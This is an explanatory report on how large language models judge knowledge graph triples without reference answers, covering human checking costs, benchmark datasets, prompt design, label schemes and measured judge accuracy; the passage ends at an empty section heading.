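# Large language models as judges of knowledge graph facts without reference answers

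## What it means to judge a triple without a reference answer

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of a subject, a predicate and an object, as in (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw). The subject is an entity, such as a person or a film, and the object is either another entity or a plain value such as a date. Warsaw is also the subject of other triples, such as those giving its country and population, so the facts form a network that software can search. Search engines, digital assistants and question-answering systems rely on such networks. A large community of editors maintains Wikidata, and a program built NELL by extracting facts from the web over several years. These and other well-known knowledge graphs, such as DBpedia and YAGO, contain false triples.

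A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acts as an LLM judge when it takes a triple as input and answers "true" or "false". The task is hard because the judge has no correct answer to compare the triple with. It relies on what the model learned in training, called its parametric knowledge, and in some set-ups also on documents or search results in its prompt.

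### Why people cannot check every triple

Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, timed people as they checked triples about films and actors. A checker first has to work out which entity the triple is about (Michael Jordan the basketball player, or the computer scientist of the same name?) and then look for evidence, if possible in more than one source. From the timings they fitted a cost function:

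cost = 45 seconds × number of distinct subjects + 25 seconds × number of triples

The first term matters a lot. Checking 174 triples about 174 different entities took 3.53 hours, while checking 178 triples about 24 entities took 1.4 hours.

Wikidata held 1,624,567,397 statements on 1 January 2025, according to *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026). Checking each one once at 25 seconds per statement, not counting the time to identify its subject, would take 11.3 million hours, or about 5,600 people working full time for a year, and editors would keep changing Wikidata in the meantime. This estimate is optimistic, since *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) puts the time at several minutes per triple when experts consult several outside sources.

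Ojha and Talukdar (2016) paid crowd workers one cent per triple in *KGEval*. At that price, judging all of Wikidata would cost about 16 million dollars, but workers would earn only about 50 cents an hour at the pace Gao and colleagues measured for unrelated triples.

So people check a sample. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2024) gives the standard definition of what the sample estimates. Each triple counts as 1 if correct and 0 if not, and the accuracy of the graph, written μ, is the mean over all its triples. The 174 triples above came from a film graph of 2.65 million, and checking them gave an estimated μ of 88%, give or take five points. That is a good estimate for half a day's work, but it means that roughly one triple in eight is wrong, and the sample doesn't show which ones outside the 174. An automatic judge would be most useful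 for labelling the rest.

### Two meanings of "gold"

Papers on this subject use the word "gold" for two different things, and it is easy to misread a claim because of it.

A reference answer is a known correct answer that the judge sees. In *Beyond Explicit Edges* (2026), the judge's prompt contains the correct answer, and the model checks whether a set of retrieved triples entails it. This is a comparison task. A model with no idea where Marie Curie was born could still do it perfectly well, because the prompt would contain "Warsaw".

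A human label is a person's verdict on the triple. The judge model is not given this label, but researchers use it afterwards to count how often the judge was right.

In this report, judging a triple without a reference answer means that the LLM lacks only the reference answer. *KGValidator* (Boylan, Mangla and colleagues, 2024) presents this as an advantage because a system that "does not require any gold references", which tend to exist only for popular benchmarks, can run on any graph. Boylan, Mangla and colleagues still needed labels to test the system, and they took them from five existing benchmarks, using 150 triples from each. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 0.57 to 0.95 across the five.

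Judging with a reference answer can be hard to distinguish from judging without one. One version of KGValidator looks up the subject in Wikidata and puts the relevant parts of the entry into the prompt. For (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw), that entry effectively contains the answer. Whether this still counts as judging without a reference depends on how much one trusts Wikidata and whether the triple originally came from there.

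Ojha and Talukdar doubted, in a footnote, that anyone could automate the whole process. They argued that if an algorithm could accurately tell true triples from false ones, it should be used to build the graph rather than to evaluate it. Boylan and colleagues in effect agree with the part about building, since they place their judge between the program that extracts triples and the graph, and add only the triples that pass. The argument seems weak against using a judge on a graph that already exists, such as Wikidata, but it does apply to a graph that the judge has already filtered. The judge's verdicts can't measure the accuracy of that graph, because it has already judged every remaining triple true, so the labels have to come from another source.

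### What a missing triple means

Suppose a graph contains nothing about whether Marie Curie ever lived in Kraków. The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) formally states two classic ways to interpret this gap. Let K be the set of triples in the graph and Kⁱ the set of triples in an ideal graph that holds every true fact. Under the closed-world assumption, a triple outside K is also outside Kⁱ, so it is false. Under the open-world assumption, a triple outside K may or may not be in Kⁱ.

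Early databases mostly used the closed-world rule, which suits a payroll or a seating plan but works badly for general knowledge. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a book-length survey, gives the example of a graph with 500 songs by Bob Dylan. Under the open-world rule, the answer to whether Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu has to be "maybe" unless the graph names another composer. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) describes one compromise, the local closed-world assumption, which treats the graph as complete for some predicates and open for the rest. Birthplace would be a sensible predicate to treat as complete, since a person has only one.

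The choice between closed-world and open-world scoring matters for knowledge graph completion, the task of predicting missing triples. In an example from Boylan and colleagues, a program proposes several books that James Joyce did write, but closed-world scoring marks each one as an error because the test data lack it. Open-world scoring doesn't count the proposals as errors, but it leaves them unlabeled, and the graph can't be used to check them because they are missing from it. Someone has to check them another way, and an LLM judge would take over this work. For *Re-thinking Knowledge Graph Completion Evaluation from an Information Retrieval Perspective* (2022), five graduate students did it by searching the internet, with two students assigned to each triple and a third to settle disagreements.

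Studies differ on whether the judge may answer "unknown". KGValidator allows true, false and "Not enough information to say". Marchesin and Silvello treat correctness as strictly binary because an atomic fact is either correct or incorrect. These positions are compatible, since Curie either was or was not born in Warsaw, but a judge may lack the evidence to tell which. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) sets problems in which "unknown" is itself the correct answer. The model gets a list of facts, a rule and an instruction to apply the open-world assumption, and must not go beyond them. This tests reasoning within a given set of facts, whereas judging real triples requires information from outside it.

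### True in the world, or supported by a text

Gao and colleagues call a triple correct if it is consistent with the real-life fact. Many projects that appear to check the same thing check something narrower. In *TripleGrader* (2026), annotators read a sentence and judge whether it accurately and completely states the relationship in a triple that software extracted from it. The false triple (Marie Curie, birthplace, Paris) therefore passes if the sentence wrongly gives Paris as her birthplace, while the true triple (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw) fails if the sentence is only about the Nobel Prize.

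Depending on the prompt, an LLM judge assesses either whether a triple is true or whether the given evidence supports it. *Beyond Questions* (2026) prompts the model to decide whether retrieved passages entail a triple, contradict it, or leave it open, and to choose "open" if the passages disagree with each other. The result is an entailment label, which can be treated as a verdict on truth only by assuming that the passages are right. An "open" label is not evidence against the triple.

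A triple can also be badly formed. *GraphMERT* (2025), which builds medical knowledge graphs, counts a triple as reliable only if the source text supports it and it makes sense as a triple, because a fact that appears in the text can still be garbled in the triple. It scores validity separately by asking an LLM for a "yes", "no" or "maybe" without any source text.

A triple can be wrong even if it appears in a well-known graph. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) audited 557 questions it had built from obscure Wikidata facts and judged some of the entries wrong or out of date. For example, Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, where Wikipedia gives 2017, and still placed Roku's headquarters in Los Gatos years after the company moved to San Jose in 2019. The Roku triple was once true, but a bare triple carries no date, so a judge with more recent information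 could correctly reject it even though the graph contains it.

Shami and colleagues deal with this by convention, counting a triple in their benchmark as true if the snapshot of the graph behind the data supports it. Taken literally, this rule would make every triple from YAGO and DBpedia true, since they all came from those graphs, yet people labeled some triples in both sets "false". The convention probably makes most sense as a requirement that the judge answer as of the date of the snapshot.

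### Scoring a judge

Take 100 triples, 85 of them true by their human labels, and an invented judge that produces these verdicts:

| | Judge answers "true" | Judge answers "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True triples | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| False triples | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Sensitivity, the share of true triples that the judge labels true, is 68/85, or 0.80. Specificity, the share of false triples that it labels false, is 9/15, or 0.60.

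The F1 scores also account for how reliable a label is once the judge has given it. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's uses of that label that were right, recall is the share of the triples deserving the label that got it, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For "true", precision is 68/74 and recall is 68/85, so F1(T) is 0.86. For "false", precision is only 9/26, because the judge labeled 17 correct triples "false" along with 9 incorrect ones. Recall is 9/15, so F1(F) is 0.44.

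Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides this. The judge above gets 77 of 100 right. A judge that answers "true" to everything gets 85 right and has an F1(T) of 0.92, but it finds no errors, so its specificity and F1(F) are both zero. Those two numbers are the first to check when choosing a judge to clean up a graph.

### The test sets

Most of the measurements that bear on LLM judges of triples come from four collections with known labels.

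FactBench is the artificial dataset, with false facts made by altering true ones. The true facts come from DBpedia and an older graph, Freebase, and cover ten types of relation. The alterations keep the types plausible, so an altered birthplace is still a place. For example, (Marie Curie, birthplace, Vienna) could occur, but not a version with "radium" as the birthplace. Two versions of the dataset are in use. Shami and colleagues use 2,800 triples, a little over half of them true. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) uses 4,219, nearly three quarters of them false.

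The sets from YAGO and NELL go back to Ojha and Talukdar. The NELL triples are about sport, while the YAGO ones range more widely. Crowd workers saw each triple as a sentence, such as "Stadium Joe Louis Arena is home stadium of sports team Red Wings", with links to a web search in case they were unsure, and marked it true, false or ambiguous. The researchers resolved the ambiguous cases themselves. They had not picked the triples at random from the whole graph. They took those that figured in certain inference rules, because their method needed such rules, so the μ of 0.99 belongs to this selection and may not hold for YAGO at large. (Marchesin and colleagues also built three sets of 20 million triples with YAGO in their names and artificial errors inside, which have nothing to do with these 1,386.)

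DBpedia is the largest and most varied of the four datasets, with 1,092 different predicates compared with 16 in YAGO. Its triples come from the October 2015 release, and at least three annotators, a mix of experts and lay people, reviewed each one. As in other datasets, the human labels contain mistakes.

The last column below shows the F1(F) the invented judge would get on each set if its sensitivity stayed at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.60.

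| Test set | Triples | μ | False triples | Source of the errors | F1(F) of the same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench, larger version | 4,219 | 0.28 | about 3,040 | altered facts | 0.72 |
| FactBench, smaller version | 2,800 | 0.54 | about 1,290 | altered facts | 0.65 |
| DBpedia | 9,344 | 0.85 | about 1,400 | errors in the graph | 0.44 |
| NELL | 1,860 | 0.91 | 161 | errors in the graph | 0.32 |
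| YAGO | 1,386 | 0.99 | 11 | errors in the graph | 0.05 |

The judge is equally good in every row. On YAGO it would reject about 275 true triples to catch six or seven of the eleven false ones, and this alone makes its F1(F) collapse. A low F1(F) on YAGO is therefore weak evidence against a judge, and even the judge's specificity there is estimated from only eleven false triples. A high F1(F) on FactBench should also be read with caution, because a swap of Warsaw for Vienna may be easier to spot than the kind of error that gets into a real graph unnoticed.

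## How a triple is put to the judge

An LLM judge receives a triple in a prompt that also lists the permitted answers. The prompt may also describe the entities, fix an output format or include a few examples that people have already judged. Boylan and colleagues began KGValidator's prompt with "Using your vast knowledge of the world" and put the subject, relation and object on separate lines. They told the model to consider synonyms and recent changes to the facts, and to accept a range of correct answers where the context allows it. This probably helps the model accept "Warszawa" as Curie's birthplace, but it could also lead the model to accept an answer that is close but wrong. They used the same wording for all five benchmarks because they regard tuning a prompt to a test set as a kind of overfitting.

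### Turning the triple into a sentence

Triples are written in a notation meant for software. Shami and colleagues list the usual problems: web prefixes such as "dbpedia.org/resource", run-together names such as "isMarriedTo", and predicates too terse to show how the subject and object relate. They therefore have an LLM rewrite each triple as a sentence, a step called verbalisation, mainly so that a search engine can find evidence for the triple.

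A cheaper method is to write one template per predicate, with gaps for the subject and object, as in *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (2025). *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) also uses templates so that the same triple always produces the same sentence, though some of the English is clumsy. Templates work well for YAGO, which has few predicates, but writing one for every DBpedia predicate would take a long time.

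*OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which writing a triple as a sentence reversed the judge's verdict. The triple comes from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and the judge was Mistral-7B, a small open model.

| Form | Text given to the judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Triple | (theophrastaceae.n.01, member meronym, pistacia.n.01) | false |
| Sentence | A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree | true |

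The suffix "n.01" marks a word's first meaning as a noun, and "member meronym" means that the object is a member of the subject. The triple therefore places the genus Pistacia in the plant family Theophrastaceae, but Pistacia belongs to the cashew family. The sentence is easier to read than the triple, but it calls the genus a tree and drops the technical predicate that showed this was a claim about classification.

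Ieng and colleagues also measured the effect on 500 triples from each of four graphs, half of them true. These are the F1(T) scores without any examples or related triples in the prompt:

| Graph | Judge reads the triple | Judge reads a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, from Freebase | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| CoDEx-M, from Wikidata | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| WN18RR, from WordNet | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Socio-Economic, built by an LLM | 0.58 | 0.59 |

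Phrasing the triples as sentences helped on Wikidata and hurt on Freebase and WordNet. None of these judges was good. Only two of the eight scores are clearly above 0.67, the F1(T) a judge would get by always answering "true" on a set where half the triples are true. A stronger model may well be less sensitive to how the triple is phrased.

An LLM that verbalises a triple may also correct it. Given (Marie Curie, birthplace, Vienna), it might write that Curie was born in Warsaw and not in Vienna, and the judge would then rightly call the sentence true. When Ieng and colleagues asked only for a sentence, the model changed the meaning of 38 out of 500 triples. They then told it to transform each triple "no matter if it is valid or not" and to avoid negative constructions, and all 500 sentences kept the meaning of their triples.

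Verbalisation can also turn a true triple into a false statement. Cui (2026), in *Bridging Structure and Semantics*, trained a small language model, UniLM, to verbalise Freebase triples. Given a triple recording that the film Lincoln was nominated for an Academy Award, it produced "Lincoln won the Academy Award for Best Picture". The film lost, so a well-informed judge would reject the sentence, and a correct triple would be counted as an error. UniLM also turned nominations for MC Hammer and Scarlett Johansson into wins. It dates from 2019 and made cruder mistakes than a current LLM would (one sentence placed Batman & Robin in the "Barack Obama" film series), but a slip from "nominated" to "won" is easy to miss in any fluent sentence.

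Adding such sentences still raised the accuracy of Cui's classifier, from 85.3% to 91.5% on one test set but only from 88.53% to 88.56% on another. The classifier read the original triple alongside the sentence and had trained on similar pairs, so it could learn how much to rely on each. An LLM judge that reads only the sentence cannot detect the change. Including both the triple and the sentence in the prompt seems an easy precaution.

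### Triples that cannot be judged as written

Better wording doesn't help if the triple leaves out something the judge needs. Boylan and colleagues found this with UMLS, a medical system of categories and relations, where (age_group, performs, social_behavior) counts as true. The triple presumably means that people in an age group can show social behaviour, but a judge can't tell from the words whether "performs" means always, often or possibly. The same problem affects (research_device, causes, anatomical_abnormality), since a device could cause an abnormality but normally doesn't. The answer depends on how UMLS defines its relations, so an ordinary web search is unlikely to find it. Using only its own knowledge, GPT-4 got just 59% of the UMLS triples right, where guessing would get about half.

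Some triples leave out part of the fact. For example, the triple (Victoria Street railway station, distanceFrom, Maitland railway station) gives no distance, so the judge can check only that the two stations exist.

Other triples lack a date, like the one about Roku's headquarters. For these, the prompt could give the date of the graph's snapshot. When a triple has a date, *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* includes it in the statement, as in a visit by Donald Trump to China "on 2017-11-08".

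Names shared by several entities can also make a triple ambiguous. In (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich), a judge can infer that Munich is Steven Spielberg's film, not the city, because Amalric is an actor. But the rest of the triple doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. GPTKB 2.0, a graph of 38.4 million triples, contains 309 entities named "Faculty of Law" and 113 named "Terminal 1". A judge given only the claim that Terminal 1 opened in 1972 cannot determine which airport to look up.

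### Describing the entity

The usual way to distinguish subjects that share a name is to add a short description of the subject. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) built GPTKB 2.0 by asking GPT-5.1 for facts about one entity after another. Their evaluation shows that a description can matter a lot.

The researchers used four labels. A triple is "true" if web sources directly support it, "plausible" if it is consistent with them but they don't state it, "implausible" if it is inconsistent with them, and "false" if they contradict it. A person labeled 200 triples. An LLM judge labeled 1,000, basing each label on what it found in a web search. In a separate comparison, three LLM judges were given triples without the subject's description, which the researchers call the "bare" task. These judges also used web search.

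| Judge | Description | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 200 triples | yes | 94.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| LLM, 1,000 triples | yes | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout | no | 79.9% | 0% | 0.2% | 19.9% |
| Opus 4.7 | no | 76.2% | 19.2% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 83.9% | 11.7% | 3.0% | 1.4% |

(The "implausible" figures in the last three rows are what remains after subtracting the other labels from 100%.)

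With descriptions, the human and LLM totals are close. The "false" rates of 2.0% and 0.5% represent only four and five triples, so they are closer than they look. Similar totals don't show that the judge and the person would agree on any particular triple. A second annotator relabeled 100 of the 200 triples and chose the same label as the first for 90. The second annotator's overall rate of "true" was 90%, which was further from the first annotator's rate than the LLM's was. Both annotators co-wrote the paper.

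*GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a shorter paper by the same three researchers, reports that removing the descriptions lowers the share of triples judged "true" from 92.8% to 80.0% and raises the share judged "false" from 0.5% to 7.7%. But 80.0% and 7.7% are exactly the averages of the three judges in the table, so the figures with and without descriptions may also come from different judges. Nearly all of the rise in "false" comes from Llama-4-Scout. Opus and Gemini mostly moved triples to "plausible", which is reasonable when a judge can't tell which John Martin a triple is about.

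People also seem to need the description. While choosing a model to build the graph, Hu and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-5.1's triples by hand without descriptions and found 83.5% true, 11 points below their later figure. The samples differed, but this suggests that much of the drop comes from ambiguous triples rather than weak judges.

The researchers acknowledge that the descriptions may bias the judge because an LLM wrote them. GPT-5.1 wrote each description from the entity's name and the triple in which the entity first appeared, and then received that description when asked for more facts. A mistake in the description can therefore spread to the triples. For example, one description presents John Martin as a statesman who represented South Carolina in the Continental Congress, but this entity was rated only "plausible" in the human check. If the state is wrong, a triple repeating it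 would still match the description, and a judge might count the match as support even though the same model wrote both.

Web search should catch some of these errors. The size of the bias is unknown, because the evaluation didn't compare GPT-5.1's descriptions with independent ones. Wikidata could supply independent descriptions for many entities, but 36.8% of a sample of 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0 were not in Wikidata. The human annotators apparently saw GPT-5.1's descriptions as well, so their 94.5% isn't a fully independent check on the LLM judge.

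### Choosing the labels

The simplest prompts allow only "true" and "false", while KGValidator adds a third label for missing information. *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (2024) gives the model a don't-know option, asks about each triple three times and takes the majority answer. GPTKB 2.0 uses four labels, splitting uncertain cases into those that lean towards true and those that lean towards false.

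Counting every answer other than "true" as an error, instead of only "false", can raise the reported error rate by a factor of ten. On the bare task, the rate goes from 19.9% to 20.1% for Llama-4-Scout, from 1.7% to 23.8% for Opus and from 1.4% to 16.1% for Gemini. The model that looks harshest also changes, from Llama by a wide margin to Opus by a small one.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference in "false" rates to how the models searched, since Opus and Gemini wrote their own queries while Llama-4-Scout used fixed templates. That may explain part of the difference, but the models themselves also differ. Llama-4-Scout never answered "plausible", so it may have treated the task as a choice between true and false. Running Llama-4-Scout with its own queries would help separate these explanations.

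Comparisons between graphs have the same problem. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used three labels to evaluate an earlier graph built from GPT-4.1. The automated judge labelled 75.5% of triples true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. A manual check of 100 triples found 75% true but only 14% false. Most of the undecided triples had parts that made no sense.

The share of triples that automated judges labeled "false" fell from 19.5% in the earlier graph to 0.5% in GPTKB 2.0. But when Llama-4-Scout judged the newer graph's triples without descriptions, it labeled 19.9% of them false. The newer graph is probably better, because the share of triples that people judged true rose from 75% to 83.5% even without descriptions. However, the fall in "false" labels greatly exaggerates the improvement.

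A prompt can also offer an "unknown" label and then discourage its use. KGValidator's prompt includes the instruction to "try to use your common sense" when the context isn't sufficient. *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) describes a judge that gathers evidence step by step and, if it reaches the step limit, must give a verdict in response to a final prompt. Every triple then gets a label, but some are assigned without enough evidence, and anyone using the labels to clean up a graph would want to know which ones.

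### Getting a usable answer

Processing thousands of verdicts automatically requires a label that software can parse, but LLMs sometimes reply with a paragraph instead. Boylan and colleagues made the model fill in a form with one field for the reason and another for the verdict, which accepts only the three permitted answers. Software checks the form and, if something doesn't fit, asks again up to three times. Similarly, in one of their set-ups, Shami and colleagues tell the model that its answer broke the format, ask again, and mark the triple invalid if it keeps failing. Invalid answers need to be reported, because leaving them out of the score could make a judge look better than it is.

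*Inside-Out* (2025) avoids invalid answers altogether. The prompt offers "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, and the researchers read the model's internal scores for these two letters, z_A and z_B, before it writes anything. The probability of "correct" is then

P(correct) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B))

The study applied this method to proposed answers to questions, but it would work just as well for triples. It gives a degree of confidence along with the verdict. However, it requires access to the model's scores, doesn't let the model reason before giving a verdict, and turns any tendency to answer "I don't know" into a number between 0 and 1.

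A judge's answer can follow the required format and still make no sense. Boylan and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B the false triple that the magician Ricky Jay is female. The model marked it valid, with the reason that Jay "identifies as male". It also accepted that Edward Norton is a record producer, because Norton has produced films. In both answers the verdict comes before the reason. An LLM writes from left to right, so if it filled in the fields in this order, the reason couldn't have influenced the verdict. Asking for the reason first is an easy fix, though it might not have helped this model, which labeled nearly every triple true.

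### How much the wording matters

Shami and colleagues gave the same models the same triples under a short, direct prompt and under a structured template with format rules and re-prompting. On DBpedia, the template cut Llama 3.1's F1(T) from 0.81 to 0.53 but raised Mistral's from 0.79 to 0.87. Mistral also got worse at finding errors, with its F1(F) falling from 0.34 to 0.23. A prompt chosen for one model can therefore be a poor choice for another, though the template changed several things at once and the scores don't show which of them mattered.

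In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Semantic Evaluation of RDF Triples* (2025), Regino, Zagatti and colleagues tested the effect of adding examples to the prompt. (RDF is a standard format for triples.) They took 300 Portuguese sentences from Brazilian online shops, each with a triple that software had extracted from it. Ten people with experience of knowledge graphs each rated 30 triples, scoring the subject, the predicate, the object and the whole triple from 1 to 5. Three families of LLMs, each in two sizes, rated the same triples with and without two examples. The models saw the source sentence, so they judged whether the triple matched it, not whether the triple was true.

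The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the model and the people rank the triples in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For whole triples, the best set-up reached 0.491. Predicates were the hardest part, with a best score of 0.244.

Adding two examples had its largest effect on the small Qwen model, whose correlation for whole triples went from 0.057 to 0.426. Elsewhere the effect was modest and not always positive:

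| Model | Without examples | With two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, small | 0.372 | 0.435 |
| Gemma, large | 0.480 | 0.443 |
| Qwen, small | 0.057 | 0.426 |
| Qwen, large | 0.358 | 0.396 |
| Sabiá, small | 0.467 | 0.421 |
| Sabiá, large | 0.375 | 0.491 |

Examples raised the average correlation across all six models from 0.35 to 0.44. Without the small Qwen model, the average rose only from 0.41 to 0.44. Perhaps the examples mainly helped that model use the scale, which the others could already do.

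These correlations may understate how good the judges were. People gave an average score of about 4.5 out of 5, so most triples were near the top of the scale, with little difference in score to rank them by. Only one person rated each triple, so the study can't show how well two people would have agreed.

Regino and colleagues had the models justify their scores in up to 30 words and asked a much larger model, DeepSeek R1, to rate the justifications. Average ratings for clarity and consistency with the scores ranged from 4.2 to 4.9 out of 5 across the twelve set-ups. But these ratings did not correlate strongly with the human scores, so a clear and consistent justification was only weak evidence that a person would have given the triple the same score.

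## Judging from the model's own knowledge

The simplest LLM judge also needs the least computation. It gets a triple and no documents, so it has to rely on its parametric knowledge. Shami and colleagues ran four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on a desktop computer, and answering a plain true-or-false question took 0.17 to 0.37 seconds per triple. At that speed, one machine could label a million triples in two to four days.

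### Recognising a fact is easier than recalling it

Shami and colleagues chose to have LLMs judge triples partly because earlier studies had found that LLMs are better at checking a stated fact than at generating one. To answer "Where was Marie Curie born?", a model has to produce the word "Warsaw". A model judging the triple (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw) only has to recognise that "Warsaw" is correct.

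Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how much knowledge a model has but can't produce on demand. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 LLMs ten questions about each. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the answer appears and had it continue. They also asked for the fact without the article, in both directions. For example, they could ask where Oasis played their first gig, or which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

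GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without the article they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. The failure rate fell to 11–12% when the models wrote out intermediate steps ("thinking") before answering.

The multiple-choice results matter most for judging. Nearly all the models were worse at producing the answer in the reverse direction, from object to subject. GPT-5, for instance, recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But the models could recognise facts that they couldn't recall. When they chose from four options, the reverse questions were no harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them.

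A judge may not benefit quite as much, because a multiple-choice question offers alternatives and guarantees that one of them is right. A model that only vaguely associates Curie with Warsaw can still pick Warsaw over Vienna, Prague and Budapest. Given only (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw), it has to decide whether that association is enough to answer "true".

### Separating knowledge from leaning

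Judges differ in what they do when they aren't sure. Suppose a judge recognises a share k of all triples, true and false alike, and labels these correctly. It guesses the rest, answering "true" with probability g. Then

sensitivity = k + (1 − k) × g

specificity = k + (1 − k) × (1 − g)

Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 equals k, the share of triples the judge recognises, while g is how often it guesses "true" on the rest. Two judges that both recognise 40% of triples can therefore have very different scores. A judge that guesses "true" on nine in ten of the triples it doesn't recognise has a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.46. One that guesses "false" just as often has a sensitivity of 0.46 and a specificity of 0.94.

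Real judges don't fit this formula exactly, because they may recognise true facts more often than errors and can be confidently wrong. The formula still helps interpret results, because if sensitivity rises and specificity falls by the same amount, the judge is only giving one verdict more often and hasn't gained any knowledge.

### Three ways to ask

FactCheck, the benchmark of Shami and colleagues, has three procedures for judging without documents:

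- Direct Knowledge Assessment asks whether the triple is true in a short prompt, with no further guidance. It serves as the baseline.
- Guided Iterative Verification, zero-shot, uses a structured template with format rules and re-prompting, and can include rules for a particular dataset.
- Guided Iterative Verification, few-shot, adds a small set of triples with their correct labels. The examples have the same content for every graph, but the researchers rewrite them in each graph's own notation.

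The examples show the judge how predicates are written in a graph without revealing any of the facts under test. Comparing the two guided versions isolates the effect of the examples. The few-shot version took roughly two to four times as long as the direct question.

None of the three gives the model new information about the triple. They can help it understand the task and the notation, but they can also make it more inclined towards one verdict.

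### Which triples the judges got wrong

Marchesin and colleagues tested four open models with a few-shot prompt that gave three true and three false examples and allowed only a true-or-false answer.

| Model (parameters) | NELL: sensitivity | NELL: specificity | DBpedia: sensitivity | DBpedia: specificity | FactBench: sensitivity | FactBench: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Command R (32 billion) | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
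| DeepSeek-V3 (685 billion) | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo (12 billion) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.93 |

The models were much better at catching FactBench's artificial errors than the natural ones in the other two sets. On average they rejected 87% of the false triples in FactBench, but only 67% of those in DBpedia and 61% of those in NELL.

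A judge can do well on artificial errors without knowing much, by rejecting whatever it doesn't recognise. An altered triple will usually look unfamiliar because it pairs two things that few texts mention together. Natural errors, however, often come from a text. NELL's program read web pages and DBpedia draws on Wikipedia, and an LLM may well have trained on the same mistaken page.

Marchesin and colleagues also tested the models on YAGO triples in which they swapped one entity for another of the same type. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 99% of the altered triples, but it also rejected more than 60% of the true ones. By the formula above, it recognised only about 36% of the triples and answered "false" to almost all the others.

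(The YAGO results contain a puzzle. Llama 3.1's sensitivity was 0.68 when a quarter of the triples were false, 0.53 when half were, and 0.67 when three quarters were. A model that sees one triple at a time can't know how many of the others are false, and with samples of 50,000 triples the differences are far too large to be chance. Something else must have varied between the runs.)

FactBench differs from the other two sets both in the origin of its errors and in covering only ten types of relation. A separate study supports the pattern, though. In *AgentKGV*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen-2.5-7B judge two sets of triples without documents. About half of the English set is false, and they made each error by replacing the object with the most similar object that occurs with the same predicate. The Korean set comes from an automatically built enterprise graph, and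 114 of its 451 triples are false because of real extraction errors.

| Test set | F1(T) | F1(F) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, artificial errors | 0.598 | 0.714 | about 0.50 | about 0.83 |
| Korean, natural errors | 0.591 | 0.375 | about 0.48 | about 0.59 |

The last two columns are calculated from the F1 scores and the numbers of true and false triples. They allow a fairer comparison than F1(F) because the Korean set has a smaller share of errors. The model accepted about half of the true triples in both sets but caught far fewer of the natural errors. On the Korean set, it was barely better than guessing. The language and subject matter also changed, so the origin of the errors explains only part of the drop.

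DeepSeek-V3's sensitivity of 0.52 on DBpedia also stands out in the table of four models. It labeled about 3,800 true triples and about 1,150 false ones as false, so more than three quarters of its "false" labels were wrong. Deleting every triple it labeled false would remove most of the errors but also nearly half of the correct facts.

The triples may be partly at fault, since they date from October 2015 and many are hard to interpret without the graph's documentation. The prompt may also have contributed, because half of its examples were false and the model could have taken this as a hint about the rest.

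Marchesin and colleagues also ran the test on GPT-4o to see whether a large commercial model would do better. It only matched Llama 3.1 on NELL and DeepSeek-V3 on DBpedia, and was slightly better than the open models on FactBench. They concluded that scale alone doesn't make a model a reliable judge.

All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025. The results of Calderon and colleagues suggest that newer models should be less limited by missing knowledge, at least on DBpedia, whose facts also come from Wikipedia. But their test was easier than judging a typical triple. When the researchers checked what the models had stored, they showed them about 100 words of the article, and they had excluded facts with an ambiguous question or more than one possible answer. They also didn't ask the models to reject a false statement on its own. The 95–98% is therefore better read as an upper limit on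 what a judge could recognise than as a forecast of its accuracy.

### Why some judges accept too much and others reject too much

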